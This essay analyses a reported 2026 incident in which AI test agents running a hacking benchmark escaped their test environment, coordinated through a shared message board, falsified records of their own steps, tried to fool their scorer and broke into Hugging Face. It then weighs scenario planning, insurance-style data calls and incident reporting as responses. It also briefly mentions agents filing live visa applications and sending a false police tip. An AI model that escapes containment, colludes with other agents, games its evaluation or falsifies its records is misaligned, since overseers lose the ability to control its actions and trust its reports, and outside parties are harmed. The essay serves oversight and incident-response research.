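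The motive also has a long history. OpenAI cites a game-playing agent it described a decade ago, which circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. That example is too general to count as anticipating the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, came closer in a 2022 essay. She argued that ordinary training would teach a capable AI to work out what its evaluators reward and do that, deceiving them when deception earned more reward.

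| Feature | Closest earlier description | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get out of a test | OpenAI's o1 system card, September 2024 | Yes, on a small scale |
| Separate agents coordinate | Veld's variant of AI 2027, January 2026, in which two scheming AIs join forces | Partial; these are superhuman AIs from rival countries |
| Agents harm an outside organization | RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, 2025 | Partial; the harm is far greater and the agents' origin is unknown |
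| Agents want to fool the scorer | Cotra's essay, 2022 | Yes for the motive, no for attacking a third party because of it |
| The developer is slow to recognize its own agents | Robot Insurgency, in which identifying the attacker takes a week | Partial; government officials are the ones in the dark |

Someone may well have published closer matches, particularly for coordination, which AI researchers had discussed for some time. The International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions the worry that agents might collude, but only in general terms. None of the scenarios described so far has hundreds of agents with separate tasks meeting by accident and dividing up the work.

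The AI Village, an existing public experiment in which agents work together, might have suggested it. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a comparison written afterward, points out that agents there also appoint themselves leaders. The Village's agents can always email the staff for help, but OpenAI's agents had no such option, and some turned to one another.

No earlier text seems to contain all five features, but that is a very strict test, since a writer who had predicted them all would mostly have been lucky. A more useful test is whether the earlier texts contained enough to act on, and for the breakout they did. A planner who had read only the o1 system card could have concluded that agents given impossible tasks will probe whatever they can reach, and could have restricted their access.

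The scenarios were also much more dramatic than the event. In Robot Insurgency, people have already died when the game begins. In July the agents stole some code and data, and Hugging Face had to replace its passwords and keys. A planner looking for the start of a robot uprising might not have taken messages about a missing file seriously.

### What surprised Cotra

Cotra has said that she was wrong about five things when the investigation began. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers. When she read that agents were leaving each other notes, she thought this might be a garbled account of something routine. She assumed they had wanted the answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to find things out for the group, or to work hard at falsifying the records of what they had done. (About 7 percent of the transcripts contained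 falsified steps, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell.)

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says even she was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail" the agents think about the scorer. She compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

Most of these surprises concern scale and form. Cotra had described the underlying motive four years earlier, but she still pictured the incident wrongly a week after OpenAI announced it. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also assumed in late July that the models had gone after the answers. So people can have a sound theory of why AI misbehaves and still not know what the misbehavior will look like.

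A developer may not have to predict what an agent will look for. An alarm that goes off whenever a test agent reaches the internet works whether the agent is looking for answers, clues about the scorer or something nobody has thought of. In the 9/11 commissioners' example, recognizing flight training as a warning sign depended on guessing the plot, at least roughly. A developer runs the computers its agents work on, so it can watch for any crossing of a boundary.

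### The four steps at OpenAI

The Commission's first step is to think about how an attack might happen. OpenAI had done part of this. The risks it says its controls were meant to address include unauthorized outside connections and too little visibility into what a model does on the network, so it had imagined an agent trying to get out. OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

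That understanding seems to have left out agents that pool their work. OpenAI now says organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers have the limited attention of individual people. It adds that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless when assessed one at a time. The main change to its threat model therefore concerns coordination, the feature least connected to anything OpenAI had already seen in a test.

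A red team could have started from the agents' side and asked what an agent with an unsolvable task would need. It would want a way out, or help from someone who had one. The team could even have listed the tasks most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. (It is easy to reason this way now, as it was for the commissioners to think of pilots.)

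OpenAI did least on the second step, choosing indicators. It is now drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The technical report doesn't mention any such list from before July.

The third step is collecting information, and here the company did fairly well. Its staff and monitoring tools picked up several signs:

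| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were not aware of the board |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
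| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the runs and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Even earlier traces seem to have gone unnoticed at the time. On May 12 an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and OpenAI has since found that agents were writing files to the server in April.

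The fourth step is defense. After July 5 OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. It resumed the tests on July 7. By the end of July 8 agents were back on the internet by another route and had a new board. Like the FAA before 2001, OpenAI had dealt with the specific threat. It had repaired the server, but the agents still had impossible tasks, plenty of time and something they shared.

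OpenAI was already monitoring some models' written reasoning, but mostly when its staff used them for coding, and less in research runs like these. It now wants to monitor every run in which a model has tools. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so it isn't surprising that the new system would catch it. A fairer test would be a kind of misbehavior that the system's designers had not seen.

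All of this rests on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how the company detected and handled the incident.

### Recognizing one's own agents

OpenAI took slightly longer to recognize its own agents than the week it takes investigators in Robot Insurgency. The agents got into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20, nine days later. (Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) dates the entry to July 9, which would make it 11 days.)

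Smith and colleagues report that RAND's players wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The July incident showed the need for both. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent system had attacked it, but could not tell whose it was. It used a Chinese AI model to analyze the attack, which explained some of the technical details but did not identify who was responsible.

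The players mostly expected attribution to come from better technical analysis. In July, the two companies already had most of the evidence between them. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Once the companies shared what they had found, they were able to attribute the attack within a day.

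OpenAI did not at first ask whether one of its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found a shared server compromised, and it was running thousands of agents on a hacking test. Someone with both facts in mind might have raised the question. But the people who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the server, and criminals use AI agents too, so the question was less obvious then than it looks now.

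The delay did little extra harm, because the attack was over before Hugging Face announced it and nobody retaliated against the wrong suspect. RAND's players were in a harder position, because they had to choose a response before they knew who or what was behind the attack. Every large developer could take the easy precaution of checking its own records whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified AI agents.

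### Three readings of the incident

Some people experienced the incident as a failure of imagination. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it jolted researchers and executives into a new understanding of what safety requires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally."

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, finds this hard to understand. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he points out that Altman has read the literature on AI risk, and calls the event "the most bog-standard possible expectation." Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) likewise notes that safety researchers and policy analysts had warned for years. On this reading, people had imagined the danger, but OpenAI didn't act on it.

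Alexander is right about the general idea and about the breakout. His case is weaker on the rest, since the details surprised even Cotra. The person on call on a Saturday in June can't use the prediction "An AI will hack someone one day" to decide whether to stop a test. The disagreement is also partly about the meaning of "failure of imagination", which the 9/11 Commission used for dangers that people had thought of but not worked through. That meaning covers much of what Alexander describes.

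Others see an ordinary failure of security and management. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls it a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the models' misbehavior. Willison (2026) was puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineering professor Daniel Alabi faults the company for assessing the model's intent only at the start, when a long task can create new risks along the way. The remedies are familiar. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended secure design and a strong safety culture, and OpenAI's own list of fundamentals includes giving each program no more access than it needs.

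Cotra answers this reading by arguing that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle," because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. That is a good argument about the future, but it doesn't show that better isolation would have failed in July.

The June 27 decision is the most informative evidence. Responders had found the message board and knew which test the agents were taking, so they did not have to imagine that agents might talk to one another. They had no rule for responding to it and no agreed view of what it could lead to. FBI headquarters was in much the same position when it received the Phoenix memo. Ordinary weaknesses explain how the agents got out, but the failure to work through what the message board meant better explains why they had a second chance to do so.

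That decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Cheating by AI models was common by then. CNAS cites a finding by METR that at least one in six successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while." To use invented numbers, if staff looked into 300 such alerts a year and one of them came before a break-in, a rule to stop the run every time would be wrong 299 times. OpenAI has now accepted a similar risk of needless pauses. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

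One incident can show how these failures combine, but it can't prove which of them usually matters most. The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, has pointed out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms someone else than one that stays inside their own systems. If another team saw a message board in the spring and shut it down, the public would probably never hear of it. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received before July, or what became of them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the choice on June 27 was unusually careless or the sort of choice that nearly always turns out fine.

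## From an imagined scenario to a decision

When OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a message board used by their test agents on June 27, nobody had decided in advance what to do about such a discovery. Most written scenarios also leave this undecided. Before a scenario can change anything, somebody has to be responsible for it. That person needs indicators to watch, an estimate of the losses, a prepared response, and a fixed point at which to use it.

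### One scenario through all five steps

In this invented scenario, a software company sells an AI agent that pays suppliers, and 20,000 businesses use it. One night the developer of the underlying model releases an update. The new version mistakes payment reminders for new invoices, so the agent pays some bills twice. Each business notices a few odd payments, but days pass before anyone realizes the payments all have the same cause.

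The businesses, the software company and the model's developer could each assume that one of the others is watching for this. Suppose the software company makes its head of operations responsible for watching, has her review the scenario every six months, and names a deputy.

She first chooses an indicator. Customers always dispute some payments, so a small rise in disputes would be hard to notice. Reports of double payments from three unrelated customers within a day of an update would be a clearer sign.

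Next she estimates the loss. If each business pays out $40,000 a day through the agent and 5 percent of that goes out twice, the overpayments come to $2,000 per business, or $40 million in all. If suppliers return half of it, customers lose $20 million a day.

She would respond by switching the agent back to the previous version of the model and pausing payments until the switch is done. She should rehearse this, because she may find that the switch takes two days or that the developer has already withdrawn the old version.

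The last step is to decide when to act. Suppose a one-day pause costs customers $1 million in late fees and prevents a full day's losses. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, a pause is worthwhile when

20*p* > 1,

which means that *p* has to be above 5 percent. So she should pause on a fairly weak suspicion. Her rule might be that the duty manager stops payments when the third report arrives, without asking anyone.

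That rule only makes sense if three reports indicate a real fault often enough. If they do one time in ten, ten pauses cost $10 million and save $20 million. At one time in fifty, the company spends $50 million to save the same $20 million. She can't tell which rate is closer to the truth without a record of past alerts.

Most proposals for handling AI risks supply one or two of these five elements and leave the rest to someone else.

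### How the terrorism data call works

The American government already makes companies estimate the losses from attacks that have not happened. After September 11, many people thought nobody could insure against terrorism. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses. An insurer pays claims up to a deductible, and after a very large attack the government pays most of the rest. The Treasury later recovers much or all of its money through surcharges on premiums, unless the insured losses exceed a limit set by law.

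Since 2016 the program has also run a yearly "data call," which Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy for AI. It works like this:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed attack scenario and publishes it.
2. Insurers estimate their total losses and divide them into six categories, which show how much they would pay themselves and how much the government would.
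3. An outside statistical firm collects the answers and gives the Treasury combined figures without company names.
4. The Treasury checks them against similar estimates from the states.

Insurers have had to take part since 2017, except those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90 percent respond. The program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers have to estimate what such a hijacking would cost them. Twenty-five years earlier, military planners dropped a hijacked airliner from an exercise because they considered it too unrealistic.

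Detailed scenarios make it possible to estimate losses. In an earlier scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive cesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. A light wind carries the cesium about ten kilometers to the northeast. An insurer can look up which of its customers are inside that area and, following the scenario's instructions, assume medical costs for every employee there. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the modeled losses exceeded $240 billion.

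These estimates are hard to check because none of the attacks has happened. Carpenter and colleagues cite reviews by the Congressional Research Service and the Treasury which found that the private market for terrorism insurance had become stronger. But the government's promise to share losses could explain that even if the data call contributed nothing. The Treasury could test the method by describing a real industrial disaster under another name and comparing the insurers' estimates with the claims they paid.

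Insurers also estimate only what an attack would cost. The data call doesn't ask how likely it is.

### A data call for AI

The fullest plan for an AI version comes from Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows." Their procedure is meant to move catastrophes out of the last group before they happen:

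1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe.
2. Experienced underwriters estimate its probability over a given period, and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that do occur.
4. The agency combines all the estimates.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figures.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

In the paper's sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it, and contaminates 20 cars on five New York subway lines. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. The paper gives no probability or loss for this attack. An underwriter would also have to guess how many of the 5,000 fall ill, which matters more than any figure in the paper. The Atlanta scenario handles that kind of question by making an explicit assumption.

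The mathematics in *Dark Speculation* is more elaborate, but its main result is simple. The expected yearly loss from a catastrophe is its frequency, λ, multiplied by its average cost, ξ. An analyst who doesn't work through scenarios notices an imaginable catastrophe only with some probability π, and so on average underestimates the loss by

(1 − π)λξ.

To use invented numbers, suppose the underwriters expect a particular catastrophe once every 50 years, at a cost of $10 billion. Their expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 30 percent chance of thinking of that catastrophe would allow for an average loss of $60 million a year, which is $140 million too little.

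That formula compares the analyst with the underwriters, who may be wrong. If the catastrophe would really happen once in 500 years, the true expected loss is $20 million a year, which is much closer to the analyst's $60 million than to the underwriters' $200 million. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero. Tetlock's experts judged every future more likely after imagining it in detail, which is a reason to doubt that people's errors about probability also average out.

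The proposed safeguard is to keep the underwriters separate from the people who write the scenarios, so they can read a frightening story skeptically and give it a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this would calm exaggerated fears of AI. It might, since underwriters lose money when they misjudge risks. But the supporting calculation assumes that underwriters correct their estimates more as the story becomes more extreme, which is the point in dispute. *Dark Speculation* also concedes that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who never read the scenario might do better. Eleven data calls can't settle this because insurers have only had to estimate losses, not probabilities.

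The procedure adds up expected losses across kinds of catastrophe, so the unpacking effect could inflate the total unless some underwriters also estimate the overall chance of an AI catastrophe.

The scenario about double payments would suit the existing format. Insurers could say how many of the 20,000 businesses they cover and whether those policies pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Many might not know, and learning that would make the exercise worthwhile. The format suits other failures less well. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread from one industry or country to another. A gradual loss of human expertise would also fit poorly because it would produce few insurance claims.

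### Easterly's weekly council

An insurer's estimate arrives once a year, and nobody has to act on it. Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, wants a much faster process that ends with one person's decision. She describes it in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), which blames the same failure of imagination that the 9/11 Commission found.

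Every week, technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review recent incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models. Then they would identify "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals and ask what the government should do now if it were true.

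Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each one, the main gaps in what the members know, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, who could order the government to run more tests, call an emergency response, or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks none of this needs a new agency or a new law.

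This is the best of the proposals on ownership. It also answers Philip Mudd's complaint about the Red Cell, because each assessment has to include steps that someone could take. Weekly meetings are too infrequent once an attack is under way, but the council could have met twice in the two weeks between the discovery of the message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. It could have helped only if OpenAI had told it about the board.

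The essay is vague about which scenarios members should focus on. They are supposed to ask about the most dangerous plausible story, but their assessment covers the most plausible scenarios, which will often be different. Easterly asks for evidence on both sides but not for probabilities. Members could record their own estimates before and after each discussion, as tabletop players could, to see whether dwelling on the most dangerous story had swayed them.

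As a precedent, she cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing technology companies shared information about threats with the government. She calls it imperfect and says it lacked a regular schedule and any guarantee that someone would act. The collaborative therefore supports her claim that rivals will share what they know, but not yet the claim that a weekly assessment leads to better decisions.

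### Plans for a loss of control

An official who decides to act needs a response to carry out. The 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues on losing control of AI found large gaps in preparedness. Developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. That monitoring can miss incidents involving open models, because anyone can modify and run one without the developer knowing.

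They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognize one. Developers would write escalation procedures, practice them regularly, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. Governments would consider requiring developers to report incidents, and would protect employees who report them on their own.

These are sensible headings for a plan, but someone still has to write the plan. One threshold might be that an AI agent is still running on computers outside its developer's control an hour after the developer tried to stop it. By that rule, the July attack would probably not have been an emergency, since OpenAI stopped the runs itself. Reasonable people could prefer a stricter rule, and it is better to argue about that before an incident than during one.

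The hardest problem is deciding when to act. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. An official would therefore have to act early, when the evidence is weakest, and accept many false alarms. The head of operations in the payments example could accept them because a needless pause cost only a twentieth of what a justified one might save. Shutting down a hospital's AI systems is far more disruptive, so a plan needs milder steps for weak suspicions, such as cutting an agent's internet access while people read its records.

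### Incident records and independent investigations

Officials need records of earlier weak suspicions to know how often such suspicions are correct. On July 28, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation organization METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every case of serious misbehavior by their agents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them.

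Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded similar behavior, and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. This work could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

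The first real investigation fell well short of this. In their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at one week of the agents' activity. They could not run the model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI had switched off even for its own researchers. They still corrected a common mistake about the agents' motive, so even limited access can be useful.

METR has also started its own record of incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 with the help of four large developers, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that staff rate each incident on how far the agent went beyond its limits and how much it did to hide this. The incidents come from public reports, private reports by companies, and METR's own tests.

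Such a collection shows what kinds of misbehavior occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble or how many incidents the companies missed. The head of operations needs that kind of number to set her threshold. Companies could supply it by recording every alert, what staff did about it, and what they later found.

The case for keeping records relies largely on examples from other industries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial plants, where formal systems collect reports of accidents and near misses so that investigators can study individual cases and look for patterns across them. Candid reports are harder to get from AI companies than this comparison suggests. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a report useful for preventing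 future failures is also useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company over the failure it describes.

### What governments and developers have adopted

Incident reporting has made the most progress. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a senior defense official, Emil Michael, to design a disclosure process. A day after that assignment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

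The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The June 27 message board would probably have qualified, since each agent was meant to work alone.

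The double payments would not count, because an agent that misreads a reminder has only made a mistake. METR's record of deliberate misbehavior would also exclude them. Ordinary mistakes repeated across thousands of businesses could still cost a great deal, and they need another channel.

Prompt reporting also depends on prompt detection. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

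Independent investigation still depends on companies' consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no federal agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and they want a body that can compel testimony and documents. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A House bill from July focuses on response instead, and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

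Illinois has gone further and passed a law. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, from January 2028, the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

Developers have adopted a few parts of this approach. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert is a decision point. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders attack the systems they use to monitor AI agents. But no government seems to have adopted an AI data call or a council like Easterly's, and no developer appears to have published a plan that takes one scenario through all five steps.

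### Too many warnings

All these proposals would produce more warnings, and by Richard Clarke's estimate the government already had tens of thousands or more before September 11.

Even good reviewers would struggle with numbers like that. Suppose a council receives 1,000 reports a year, and five of them come before a serious incident. If its reviewers correctly flag four of the five and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others, they will have about 104 flagged reports, of which about 100 are false alarms. Easterly supports her case with the warnings that preceded the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Those warnings all came true, but judging the burden of acting on warnings also requires counting the ones that didn't.

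An AI register would need to sort its reports and merge duplicates, because ten companies using one model may all report the same fault. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in August CISA cut Gold Eagle, a federal cybersecurity clearinghouse, back to roughly this job. Gold Eagle now feeds an existing system for handling software vulnerabilities.

*Dark Speculation* proposes writing another scenario only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. This rule is correct in principle but hard to apply, because an agency would have to guess the value of a scenario nobody has thought of yet.

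An expiry date is easier to apply. On that date, the owner either renews the scenario and gives a reason, or drops it. The owner might drop a scenario that later proves right, much as the FAA closed its file on the Libyan plot two years before the attacks. An owner who drops a scenario should therefore write down what would reopen it. There seems to be no research on whether expiry dates improve decisions.

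### Vivid but unlikely threats

Writing a scenario costs little compared with preparing for it, and a large loss estimate can make almost any preparation look worthwhile. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent half the damage from a $10 billion catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the safeguard saves an average of $50 million a year and pays for itself in one year. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it takes ten years to pay for itself, and at 0.01 percent it takes a century. An official who has only the $10 billion figure can't tell which case applies, and this is the main weakness of copying the terrorism data call unchanged.

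As a safeguard, a council could record a probability next to each loss. But nobody can score a single estimate of one in 1,000, and the evidence that training and averaging improve forecasts comes from questions whose answers are soon known. The council could therefore also record forecasts of ordinary events, such as how many agents will get past a test's boundaries next month. After a year it would know which forecasters to trust more, at least on questions of that kind.

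*Dark Speculation* also warns against the crudest rule, under which a government adopts the strictest regulation because someone has imagined the end of the world. Any such scenario should include what people would do to stop the catastrophe.

### Who chooses the scenarios

A single Treasury office writes the terrorism scenarios. In Easterly's council, AI companies would help interpret incidents involving their own and their competitors' models. They have the knowledge needed, but also an interest in which stories the government takes seriously. Evaluators have interests too. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million within six months, partly for investigating AI incidents, so it would gain work if companies accepted its proposal.

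Even honest writers tend to choose scenarios they already understand. *Dark Speculation* recommends using varied teams and having someone audit how they choose scenarios. It also raises a problem specific to AI, which is that a misaligned system could read the published scenarios and pick something that isn't in them. It suggests keeping some scenarios private, but that makes outside review harder.

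There is some evidence that outside reviewers find problems. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI and also found several. But these reviewers were testing existing systems, and it is unknown whether outsiders would notice a missing scenario as reliably.

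Review also has to survive a change of government, which Global Trends eventually failed to do. The terrorism data call is harder to suppress, since Congress created the program, the Treasury publishes each scenario and hundreds of insurers have to answer it. Easterly's assessments would be classified, and a White House that disliked one could ignore it. Sending every assessment to the congressional intelligence committees as well would at least ensure that someone outside the White House knew about it.
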